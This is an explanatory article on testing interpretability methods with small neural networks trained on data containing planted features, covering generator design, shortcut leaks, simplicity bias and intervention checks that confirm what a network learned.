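# Testing interpretability methods on small neural networks with planted features

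## How a planted-feature test works

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A person who reads through the final weights learns very little about what the network computes. An interpretability method is any procedure that takes a trained network, often together with some data, and returns an account of what the network computes, such as a picture of some weights, a score for each input, a list of concepts, or a formula. A planted-feature test applies such a method to a case with a known answer. The researcher invents a rule, generates data that obey it, trains a small network on the data, and checks whether the method recovers the rule.

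Researchers plant features because ordinary data come with no known answer against which to check an interpretation. In *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a typical example from the Python library scikit-learn, the code trains a network with 40 hidden neurons on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network classifies about 95% of the test digits correctly, and the code then draws the 784 incoming weights of each of 16 neurons as a small grey picture. Suppose one picture has a dark curve in it. We can't look up whether the curve is a stroke detector that the network relies on or an accident of the training run, which the example deliberately cuts short after eight passes through the data.

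People often judge explanations by eye. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) complain that many studies still rely on the principle of "You'll know it when you see it", backed by a handful of examples. This is unreliable because a result can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test on an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity. The classifier predicted the sentiment of the sentences with some success, but only because the sentences themselves carried that information, not because the network had learned anything about sentiment.

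### The network and its parts

Most of the tests in this field use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers. With one hidden layer and a single output, its formula is

y = w₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the list of input numbers. The matrix W₁ has one row for each hidden neuron. Each neuron multiplies every input by the matching weight in its row, adds up the products, and adds its constant from b₁, the bias. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative results with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The output y is a weighted sum of the ReLU results, with weights w₂, plus a constant b₂. Without the ReLU, the formula would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and the network couldn't compute many simple rules.

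The rest of this section uses a small example with five inputs, x₁ to x₅, each either 0 or 1. The label is x₁ AND x₂, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. One hidden neuron is enough to compute it. With weights (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and bias −1, the neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the network outputs that value. The sum inside the brackets is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Otherwise it is 0 or −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output always equals the label.

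In this network the neuron and the feature coincide, which makes the terms look simpler than they are. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, a property of the input that people can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last and admit that it is slightly circular. The choice matters less with planted data, because a planted feature is whatever pattern or rule the researcher put into the data to determine the label. Superposition is a harder problem. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons, and a researcher who examines one neuron at a time will find mixtures of features. In one of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues built, five features fit into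 two dimensions, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, once each feature is absent 90% of the time.

### The test in order

Before creating any network, the researcher writes a generator, the program that produces the inputs and their labels. In the example, it tosses a fair coin for each of the five inputs and computes the label from the rule. There are 32 possible combinations of inputs, and 8 of them have the label 1. The conjunction of x₁ and x₂ is the planted feature. The other three inputs are distractors, which have no effect on the label.

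The researcher then trains the network from small random weights, as in any other project. Setting the weights by hand, as above, would give a network with a fully known mechanism, but interpretability methods have to work on trained weights, which are usually messier.

Then the researcher confirms that the network learned the rule, because networks sometimes ignore a planted feature and use something else. Fairly good accuracy is not enough, since a network that outputs 0 for everything is right on 24 of the 32 inputs, and so is one that copies x₁. With five binary inputs, the researcher can run all 32 and look at every output. An image of 784 pixels has too many possible values for that, so the researcher has to rely on fresh samples and deliberate changes to the inputs.

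The researcher then applies the interpretability method, and must do so without using the planted answer. Many methods have settings to choose, and someone who expects x₁ and x₂ to rank highest can keep adjusting the settings until they do. Dembinsky and colleagues warn of this kind of confirmation bias, especially when developers judge explanations of their own systems.

The last step is to compare the method's report with the planted answer, which works only if both describe the same kind of thing. Lecture slides by Kang contain a small network for exclusive-or, the rule that exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output weights are 1 and −2. With output weights of 1 and −1, the network computes x₁ OR x₂ instead, and with 0 and 1 it computes x₁ AND x₂. The first layer is identical in all three networks, so a method that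 uses only first-layer weights can identify the right two inputs but cannot distinguish the three rules. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the researcher wanted to recover the inputs or the rule. The comparison can also be difficult when the report and the planted answer use different words. In the synthetic images used in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), one planted difference was between empty and filled shapes, and the method's top concepts were "loops" and "spots". A person can accept that as a match, but a script that searches for the word "filled" would record a failure.

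A planted-feature test calibrates an interpretability method by applying it to a network whose true explanation is already known, much as a laboratory checks a balance with a known mass before weighing anything else. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that a ground-truth explanation of a model, if one existed, would itself be a good explanation and leave nothing to study. That is correct for the AND network, which can be explained without the method. How far the calibration carries over to larger networks is a separate and serious question.

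### Data, network and report

A planted-feature test involves three structures: the one the researcher wrote into the data, the one the network learned in training, and the one the method reports. Differences between the report and the planted rule can come from the network as well as the method, so comparing only those two is not enough. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) likewise distinguishes the features responsible for the label in the data-generating process from the features that influence the model's prediction. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the network, whatever the data contain.

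In the running example the possibilities look like this:

| The network computes | The method reports | Agrees with the planted rule | Agrees with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ and x₂ | yes | yes |
| x₁ AND x₂ | x₃ | no | no |
| x₃ | x₃ | no | yes |
| always 0 | x₁ and x₂ | yes | no |

Each of the bad outcomes is easy to produce. For example, we can add a second hidden neuron to the correct AND network, with a weight of 5 on x₃ and an output weight of 0. The new neuron has no effect on the output, but a method that ranks inputs by their largest first-layer weight will now put x₃ at the top, which is an error in the method rather than the network.

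Suppose that in the training sample, x₃ happened to be 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ were both 1, a shortcut the researcher never intended. A network that passes x₃ straight to the output would fit every training example. A faithful method would report that this network uses x₃, and the naive test would mark that answer wrong.

The worst case is a network that always outputs 0. A "method" that correlates each input with the labels, without examining the network, will name x₁ and x₂ for this network or any other. It will get full marks even though this network's output depends on neither input, and the score will not reveal the problem.

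When an explanation scores badly, the evaluator does not know whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) named this difficulty in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. One example in the paper is a synthetic dataset of clustered points, with a planted list of the variables that matter for each cluster. For one cluster, the list left out the horizontal variable, but the trained MLP's nearest decision boundary used that variable to separate the points. An explanation that correctly reported the network's use of the variable would have been marked wrong against the list.

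The effect can be large. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) compares three networks on chest X-rays, which are natural data, using regions marked by people as the correct answer. The explanation method, Grad-CAM, draws a heat map over the image, and the score was how often the map's peak fell inside the marked region. For one lung condition, the score was 0.11 for an ordinary network, 0.58 for a version tuned towards the marked region, and 0.03 for a version tuned away from it. The three networks were almost equally good at the diagnosis and the explanation method was the same throughout, so a reader who saw only the scores could easily mistake a change in the network for an improvement in Grad-CAM.

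Researchers disagree about the remedy. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues derive the answer from the network itself by removing one component of the input and recording how far the output falls. Synthetic data let them do this without leaving an unnatural hole in the image. For the AND network and an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1, setting either of them to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, and setting a distractor to 0 changes nothing. For the network that copies x₃, the same procedure correctly gives all the credit to x₃. However, a method that happens to measure the same drop will do well by construction. The procedure also gives every component a score of zero when x₁ and x₂ are both 0, although the rule still depends on them.

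Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test explanation methods on models simple enough to read directly, such as logistic regression, where each input's contribution is its weight times its value. If an explanation doesn't match those contributions, the explanation is wrong. Akhavan Rahnama concedes that success on a transparent model does not show that a method will work on an opaque one.

A planted-feature test on an MLP sits between the two. It uses an ordinary trained network and adds a confirmation step to try to establish that the network learned the rule planted in the data. If that step is sound, a mismatch between the planted rule and the method's output counts against the method. If the researcher skipped it, the mismatch could also mean that the network never learned the rule.

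### Hinton's family trees and the MONK's problems

The idea is nearly as old as the training of multilayer networks by backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each weight should change. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) made up two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in total. Twelve relationships such as father, aunt and nephew gave 104 facts of the form "Colin has an aunt". The network received a person and a relationship and had to produce the right relative or relatives. Each person was represented by one active input unit out of 24, so the input carried no information about age, nationality or family. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and held back four. In two runs from different random starting weights, the network got all four right once and three right the other time.

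The network then had to encode each person in a layer of only six units, and Hinton drew the weights into each unit as black and white rectangles. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. To make the weights easier to read, Hinton had shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that only weights that kept reducing the network's error stayed large.

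None of the six units encoded sex. Hinton thought this was probably because every relationship term already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman), which makes the sex of the person in the question redundant. An interpretability method that reported a sex feature from these weights would have been wrong about the network, even though the family trees contain that attribute. Hinton's analysis was informal by present standards, since he matched units to attributes by eye and computed no score.

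*The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) introduced explicit planted rules and a check on every possible input. It compared learning programs on an artificial world of 432 possible robots, each described by six attributes, including head shape, body shape and jacket colour. The first rule was that the head and body have the same shape or the jacket is red. The second was that exactly two of the six attributes take the first value on their list. The third combined jacket colour, body shape and whether the robot holds a sword, and about 5% of its training labels were deliberately wrong. The programs learned from 122 to 169 robots and then had to classify all 432.

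An MLP trained by backpropagation scored 100%, 100% and 93.1% on the three rules. Weight decay, the shrinking of weights that Hinton had also used, raised the last score to 97.2%. ID3, a program that builds decision trees, scored 67.9% on the "exactly two" rule. Only 142 of the 432 robots satisfy that rule, so a program that always answered no would have scored 67.1%.

Some of the competing programs printed the rules they had found, so a reader could compare them with the planted ones. When the planted rule picked out robots with matching shapes or red jackets, one program returned it almost word for word. A related program returned a chain of intermediate definitions that looked nothing like the planted rule but turned out to be logically equivalent. The MLP printed no rule. It classified every possible robot correctly, which showed what function it computed but not how its weights computed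 it.

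## Building data with only the planted features to learn

The generator for the AND example needed only five coin tosses and a conjunction. Larger generators are harder to get right, because a rule about a few inputs usually creates other patterns in the data that a network can use as shortcuts.

### Choices in writing a generator

The label rule determines how well each planted input predicts the label on its own. If x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin flips and the label is x₁ AND x₂, learning that x₁ is 1 raises the chance of a positive label from 1/4 to 1/2, so correlating each input with the label will identify both planted inputs. If the rule is exclusive-or, the chance is 1/2 whatever x₁ is, and only the two inputs together predict the label.

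In *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) set out to challenge methods that examine one variable at a time, but each coordinate in their RING dataset reveals part of the answer, as they acknowledge. A point in the unit square is positive if it lies in a ring around the centre. By their formula, points with a first coordinate below 0.03 are always negative, while about 80% of those with a first coordinate near 0.27 are positive. Mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, picked out both ring variables every time, even among 2,048 candidates.

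Adding distractors makes lucky guesses rarer. Picking two inputs at random finds both planted ones 1 time in 10 with five inputs, and about 1 time in 2 million with 2,048. But distractors also make the rule harder to learn. Passemiers and colleagues kept each dataset at 1,000 examples, and on RING every predictor except the random forest (a collection of decision trees) performed close to chance once there were more than 32 variables. A network that performs this poorly has not learned the ring, so an interpretability method cannot recover it from the network.

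Adding noise adjusts the difficulty more gradually. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) adds a small shape to a noisy image of 64 by 64 pixels, giving the shape a weight α between 0 and 1 and the noise a weight of 1 − α. Noise in the labels instead limits accuracy. If the generator flips 5% of the labels at random, no predictor that sees only the inputs can average more than 95% on fresh examples.

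Correlations between inputs can make it unclear which inputs should count as important. Suppose x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s depends on the label and n is noise. A network can compute x₁ − x₂ to get s exactly, so it will put a large negative weight on x₂, even though x₂ has no relation to the label. An input like x₂ is called a suppressor variable. Clark and colleagues create suppressors by blurring the noise, so that pixels outside the shape share noise with pixels inside it. They count the outside pixels as unimportant because those pixels have no statistical association with the label. Someone who wants a faithful account of the network would have to count them as important, so the researcher should decide which answer is correct before running any method.

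The generator's class balance affects both the score of a network that always gives the same answer and the mechanism that the interpretability method has to explain. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) report that when 90% of the training examples are positive, very few hidden neurons end up with negative output weights.

The last choice is how closely the negatives resemble the positives. For an AND of four inputs with balanced classes, a network that checks only three of the inputs still gets 96.7% accuracy if the negatives are spread evenly over the other 15 combinations, because it is wrong on only one of them. If every negative is a near miss, with exactly one of the four inputs off, the same network gets 87.5%, so the error is much easier to notice. But near misses also let a network separate the classes perfectly by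 counting, because positives have four inputs on and negatives have three. Adler and colleagues' generator for clauses of this size turns on extra inputs so that the total ranges from four to six in both classes.

### Boolean rules, images and tables

Boolean generators provide the most complete ground truth. The planted feature is a formula that specifies both the relevant inputs and how they combine, and with 16 binary inputs the researcher can check a network on all 65,536 combinations. However, the inputs have no natural layout, so a person looking at the weights sees columns in an arbitrary order and may not notice a pattern until someone sorts them by the planted formula.

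Images are the easiest data to inspect by eye. XAI-TRIS uses images of tetrominoes, the four-block pieces from the game Tetris. In the simplest task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. The answer key is a mask, a list of the pixels that matter. It covers both locations in every image, because an empty top left corner is as informative as a filled bottom right one. In the exclusive-or task, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. All four combinations are equally common, so neither shape predicts the class by itself. The masks for the two tasks contain the same two shapes, so a mask shows where the evidence is but doesn't show which rule determines the class.

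Even the location of a planted feature can be debatable. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generate pictures of cells that are plain, crossed by a bar or marked with a plus sign. Their masks give 0.9 to pixels that distinguish the classes and 0.4 to pixels that only show where the cell is. But a plain cell differs from a barred one by the lack of a bar, and a missing bar has no pixels to mark. They admit that their masks are subject to human judgment and that there may be no unique way to define them. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape's pixels as the correct answer. This assumes, reasonably, that a network will use those pixels.

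Image size also matters in practice for a small MLP, because a 64-by-64 image gives each hidden neuron 4,096 incoming weights. *EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform that uses the tetromino images, notes that the generator also works at 8 by 8 pixels, which reduces this to 64 weights per neuron.

Tabular functions suit questions about degree. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained an MLP on three variables between 0 and 1, with a positive label when

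0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The weights rank the variables, and a person can plot each term as a curve, but the ranking holds only on average. When all three variables are 1, the sum is 0.875, and setting x₃ to 0 leaves 0.75, so the label doesn't change. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves at most 0.375, so no input is positive without x₁. An answer key for single predictions has to come from calculations like these. Each variable is allowed only evenly spaced values and is lowered one step at a time, so that altered inputs are still of the kind the network saw in training.

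### Exact reference values in XAI-Bench

Another advantage of tabular generators is that the researcher knows the distribution of the inputs. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, a library that uses this known distribution to test attribution methods, which score each input's contribution to one output.

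Many of these methods approximate Shapley values. To compute a Shapley value, we reveal the inputs to the network one at a time, record how much its expected output changes at each step, and average over every possible order. Each step requires the expected output when some inputs are fixed and the others are unknown, which depends on the distribution of the unknown inputs given the fixed ones. With real data, researchers have to estimate this distribution, often from very few examples near the fixed values.

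When researchers generate the data themselves, a formula can give the distribution of some inputs given the others. In the main XAI-Bench experiments, the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and the same correlation ρ between every pair. With two inputs, x₁ given x₂ has mean ρx₂ and variance 1 − ρ². The researcher can sample from this distribution and average the network's outputs as precisely as needed. The labels come from one of four families of function: linear, piecewise constant, piecewise linear, or a sum of nonlinear terms.

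Suppose a network outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and we want to explain its output at x₁ = x₂ = 1 with ρ = 0.5. Before we reveal either input, the expected output is 0. If we reveal x₁ first, the expected output rises to 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If we reveal x₂ first, the expected output rises to 0.5, because x₂ is informative about x₁, and x₁ then adds the other 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives reference values of 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, so a quarter of the credit goes to an input that the network does not use.

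The calculation is exact, but its result depends on the data as well as the network. Liu and colleagues point out this effect and also provide an "interventional" version that treats the unknown inputs as independent of the fixed ones. This version gives 1 and 0 in the example and is the better reference for testing faithfulness.

Because ρ can be adjusted, XAI-Bench can also show where a method begins to fail. On MLPs trained on linear data, most methods scored above 0.9 at ρ = 0 on a measure that compares each attribution with the effect of replacing that input alone. Scores generally fell as ρ rose, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, lost as much as 90% of its score at ρ = 0.99. Results also depended on the measure. For an MLP at ρ = 0.5, breakDown had a correlation of −0.13 with the exact Shapley values, worse than random scores, but it came first on a measure of whether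 a method ranks inputs in the right order.

The number of subsets of inputs doubles with each new input, from 32 for five inputs to more than a million for 20, so nobody can compute the exact values this way for an image.

### A counting shortcut, worked in full

One possible generator has 16 binary inputs in eight pairs. It picks a number k from 2 to 6, each equally likely, and turns on k inputs at random. The label is true if both members of at least one pair are on, so the rule is eight ANDs joined by OR. Adler and colleagues trained networks on formulas of this form. The rule does not involve counting, but a complete pair is more likely when k is larger, so the number of active inputs also helps predict the label.

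To find how often the label is true, it is easier to count the false cases. The label is false when the k inputs that are on all come from different pairs. There are C(8,k) ways to choose the pairs, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and 2 ways to choose a member of each. Since there are C(16,k) possible inputs in total, the chance of a true label is

1 − C(8,k)·2ᵏ / C(16,k)

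| Inputs on (k) | Possible inputs | Inputs with a true label | Chance of a true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 8 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 560 | 112 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1,820 | 700 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 4,368 | 2,576 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 8,008 | 6,216 | 0.78 |

The more inputs are on, the more likely it is that two of them form a pair. A rule that answers true when five or six inputs are on, and false otherwise, is right about 74% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering false. The counting rule needs only one sum with equal weights on all 16 inputs, so gradient-based training can find it easily.

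This shortcut is awkward for an interpretability test because it and the planted formula both depend on all 16 inputs. A method that lists the relevant inputs would give a list that matches the answer key whether the network counts or checks pairs.

Balancing the classes overall, by discarding false examples until half the labels are true, doesn't fix the problem. The counting rule still scores about 73%, while the score for a constant answer drops to 50%, so counting now has a larger advantage over a constant answer.

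The labels must be balanced for each k, the number of inputs that are on. The generator picks k, tosses a coin for the label, and draws random examples with k inputs on until one has that label. The count then doesn't predict the label, so the counting rule scores exactly 50%. All 16 inputs play the same role in the formula, so for a given k each is on with probability k/16 in both classes, and no single input predicts the label either.

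However, this repair creates a new regularity. Only eight of the 120 inputs with k = 2 are true, and they now make up half of the examples with that count. Each planted pair appears in those examples 14 times as often as any other pair. Over the whole dataset, two partners are both on in 6.8% of examples, compared with 5.8% for two unrelated inputs. Given tens of thousands of examples, a researcher could find all eight pairs from the inputs alone. This doesn't give the network a shortcut to the label, but an interpretability method that examines the data could "recover" the pairs without revealing anything about the network.

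Another option is to fix k at 5 and draw all 4,368 inputs equally often. This removes both regularities and leaves a mild imbalance, with 59% of labels true. But the set of inputs is narrower, and different rules can give the same labels on it. With exactly five inputs on, some pair is complete whenever at least four pairs are empty, so a network could learn to detect empty pairs instead of complete ones. No option is perfect, so a researcher should pick the generator whose remaining regularities interfere least with the method under test.

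### Checks for further leaks

The most direct check for shortcuts is to scramble the planted feature, train a new network on the result, and see whether it does better than chance. The scrambling has to preserve every other relationship between the inputs and the label. Shuffling the labels doesn't work because it destroys the shortcuts along with the rule. In the example with pairs, the researcher keeps each example's label and its value of k but chooses again at random which k inputs are on. A network trained on a scrambled version of the original generator's data can still reach 74% accuracy. If the labels are balanced within each k, it should get 50%, give or take half a percentage point of sampling error on 10,000 test examples.

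The toy dataset in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) would have failed this check. Its stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and its moons were in the other two quarters. A three-layer MLP trained on 4,000 images learned the location instead of the shape, as The Gradient's *Shortcuts* explains. If we replaced every star and moon with the same disc in the same place, a network could still predict the labels from location.

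An easier check is to train a simple classifier on surface properties such as counts, lengths or average brightness. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) does this for question-and-answer datasets, using six properties of the text. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 means no leak. One dataset of accurate and made-up answers scored 0.973, largely because the made-up answers were much longer, while another scored 0.509. The check can miss leaks through properties the researcher didn't include.

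Accuracy above or below the best achievable level can indicate a problem. If 5% of the labels are random flips and a network gets 98% on a large fresh sample, the generator must somehow be leaking which labels were flipped. If a network stops near 74% on the pairs problem, it has probably learned to count.

Relevant and irrelevant inputs should also have equal variance. Otherwise a method can find the planted inputs just by ranking all inputs by variance, and differences in scale will distort any comparison of weights. For this reason, Passemiers and colleagues sampled both kinds of input from the same uniform distribution in four of their five datasets.

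*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) shows how long a variance leak can go unnoticed in benchmarks for causal discovery, where an algorithm must work out which variables cause which. Several research groups had generated data by making each variable a weighted sum of its causes plus fresh noise. Variance tends to build up along a chain of causes, so effects usually vary more than their causes. Sorting the variables by variance and then running ordinary regressions matched the leading algorithms. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled all the variables to equal variance, the leading algorithms failed to recover the planted graph. The rescaled data still contained a telltale pattern in the covariances, so equal variance does not guarantee that a generator is free of leaks.

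A regularity can also follow from the task itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, generated logic puzzles, each with facts, if-then rules and a statement to prove. An extra rule can only make more statements provable, so the number of rules predicts the answer much as k does above. The statement was provable in about 50% of the puzzles with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. BERT scored at least 95% on fresh puzzles from the generator it was trained on, including those that needed six steps of reasoning. On six-step puzzles from a second generator, which chose the labels before the rules, it scored 57%. Balancing the labels for each number of rules up to 80 raised that to 68%, so the number of rules was only part of the problem.

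To balance the puzzles without changing how common each number of rules was, they also had to generate ten times as many as they kept. Going up to 110 rules would have taken more than a hundred times as many. Removing three such regularities together required at least 56 times as many puzzles for just one combination of values. They conclude that nobody can list all the regularities of this kind, let alone remove them. *RobustLR* (2022), a later set of logic puzzles, only keeps the labels roughly even within each puzzle's set of facts and rules.

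Checks can refute the claim that a dataset contains only the planted features to learn, but they can't prove it. Even when a check finds a leak, a network trained on the data may not have used it. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026), a classifier could detect a regularity in synthetic training data for language models, but models trained on the data didn't measurably rely on it. In a small generator, removing a leak is usually easier than working out whether it matters. Where removal is impractical, the researcher has to examine the trained network to see whether it uses the leak.

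## Checking that the network learned the planted features

A trained network can be highly accurate without using the planted features. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, gives an example. The labels in a synthetic dataset depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A network can therefore reach high accuracy by using C and D instead. An attribution method that correctly reports C and D is then scored as wrong, because the planted features are A and B.

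Their remedy is a generator that draws points from well-separated clusters. Within each cluster the features are independent, and a random list determines which of them affect the label. Agarwal and colleagues give a theorem that any accurate model trained on these data will follow the planted explanation. However, the clusters have different centres, so the features are not independent over the whole dataset, and each one carries information about which cluster a point belongs to. Akhavan Rahnama's clustered points, described earlier, had a similar design, and the MLP trained on them used a variable that was not on the planted list. A good generator makes it more likely that the network learned the planted features, but researchers still need to check.

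A network may also ignore a planted feature because it can do the task without it. In the simplest *XAI-TRIS* task, where a T marks one class and an L the other, an MLP could detect only the T and classify everything else as an L. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a similar case in a graph neural network, which takes nodes and links as input. The network's bias terms made it predict one class by default, so it never used the pattern planted for that class, and no explanation method could have found that pattern. Making the background uninformative, as in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, prevents a network from using the background instead of the planted shape, but the network could still rely on a few corners of the shape and ignore the rest.

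### Competition between simple and complex features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) used data in which one simple feature and 49 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Each feature was one coordinate of the input. The first coordinate was above 0.1 for positive examples and below −0.1 for negative ones, so one threshold separated the classes. Along each of the other coordinates, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds.

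Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network used by replacing some of them with random values from the same distribution, which broke their link to the label. Scrambling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Scrambling all 49 complex coordinates at once had no effect, even on the raw outputs. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates and 2,000 hidden neurons. Yet the networks could learn the bands in the complex coordinates, because they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the simple coordinate was removed. The tendency to learn simple functions first, or to learn only those, is called simplicity bias.

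The bias persisted even when the simple feature was the less accurate predictor. In another dataset, 10% of examples had an uninformative value in the simple coordinate, which limited any network that used it alone to 95% accuracy. The complex coordinates, now with seven bands each, still predicted the label perfectly. MLPs of six different sizes scored 94% to 95% on test data, and scrambling the simple coordinate lowered their accuracy to about 50%. A researcher who saw only the 95% test accuracy might conclude that the network had learned nearly all of the planted structure, when it had learned one feature out of 50. Shah and colleagues also proved that, on a simplified dataset, gradient descent gives a network with one hidden layer much larger weights on the simple input than on the complex one.

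They found the same thing with pairs of images in which a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Large image networks used only the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the test with a four-layer MLP. Swapping in a digit from the other class gave nearly 100% error, while swapping the vehicle made no difference. Muon, a newer training algorithm that makes relatively larger updates to less prominent directions in the weights, didn't help. The MLP began to use the vehicles only after it was retrained from scratch several times, each time with the strongest directions in the weight matrices of earlier rounds blocked. The bias probably arises because examples the network already classifies well produce very small gradients, so once the digits are enough, little pushes the network towards using the vehicles.

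In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested when a network relies on an easy feature over a more reliable hard one. They trained a five-layer MLP on 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract, and the other half carried a hard, exclusive-or feature. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, while the easy one matched it in 50% to 100%, depending on the training set. They then tested each feature on data in which the other no longer predicted the label. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it had matched the label in only 80% of training examples.

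In one set of image experiments, networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture when two of these predicted the label equally well. A simple classifier reading these features from an untrained network was also most accurate for colour and least accurate for texture. Running such a classifier before training the network is therefore a low-compute way to predict which planted feature the network is likely to neglect.

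### The amount of training data

Hermann and Lampinen trained their MLPs on only 256 examples, and recent work suggests that the outcome depends heavily on this number. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Using a feature costs a fixed number of bits, L, to describe the rule, plus an average of D bits per example for whatever the rule fails to predict. For N examples, the total is L + N·D. A complex feature therefore becomes the cheaper choice when N exceeds

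(L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

For instance, if the complex feature takes 1,500 more bits to describe and saves 0.3 bits per example, the switch comes at 5,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits, where colour was a simple but unreliable clue to the label and shape was a better one. With more data, networks moved from colour to shape. The change was gradual, but the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations.

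The formula also fits the first experiment by Shah and colleagues. If both features predict the label perfectly, D is the same for both, and no amount of data will make the complex one worth learning. So a researcher who wants a network to learn two features should make sure each provides information the other lacks.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) found a similar dependence on data with parity features, which depend on whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of 1s. With two competing features, MLPs learned to use the better one in every condition once they had 80,000 examples. A harder dataset combined one perfect feature with five weak ones, each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, MLPs reached about 99.9% accuracy on the training data, but they usually struggled to use the perfect feature if it spanned ten or more bits. If the weak features make independent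 errors, a majority vote among them is right only 68% of the time, so these networks must have memorised many of their training examples. This problem would show up in accuracy on fresh data but not in training accuracy.

### Learned features that are hard to see

A network can use a planted feature fully and still show little sign of it in its hidden activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer MLP with two separate outputs on 32 binary inputs. One output was trained to copy a single input, and the other to compute whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Over ten runs, the networks learned both tasks perfectly.

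The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the activity along the two directions in which it varied most, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature was invisible. But the network did depend on the hard feature. By shifting the activity along the direction associated with it, they could flip the hard output and leave the easy one unchanged.

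If a method that looks for large variation misses the hard feature in this network, the failure is due to the method. The gap between the variation explained by the easy and hard features also depends on details largely unrelated to what the network computes. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, and rare features explained less variation than common ones. With the popular optimiser Adam and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), the hard feature even explained slightly more variation than the easy one.

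Conversely, a network may not use a feature that a classifier can read from its hidden layers, as with the untrained BERT model described earlier. In the experiment with digits and vehicles, a classifier could tell cars from trucks with 65% accuracy from the middle layers of early-round MLPs, although swapping the vehicles barely affected those networks' outputs. To show that a network uses a feature, a researcher has to change something and see whether the output changes.

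### An intervention protocol

Before training, the researcher uses the data generator to calculate the best possible accuracy and decides how close to it a network must come. Networks that fall well short on fresh data fail the check, and the researcher runs the interventions only on the rest.

The central step is to change one planted feature and hold everything else fixed. The researcher can do this by flipping a bit in a binary input, or by rerunning an image generator with the same background and noise but a different shape. The rule gives the correct label for the altered input, and the network's output should change exactly when that label does. For x₁ AND x₂, flipping x₁ should change the output only when x₂ is 1. The researcher then changes each distractor and suspected shortcut in the same way, which should leave the output unchanged. It is best to record the raw output as well as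 the predicted class, because a distractor can shift the raw output without changing the predicted class.

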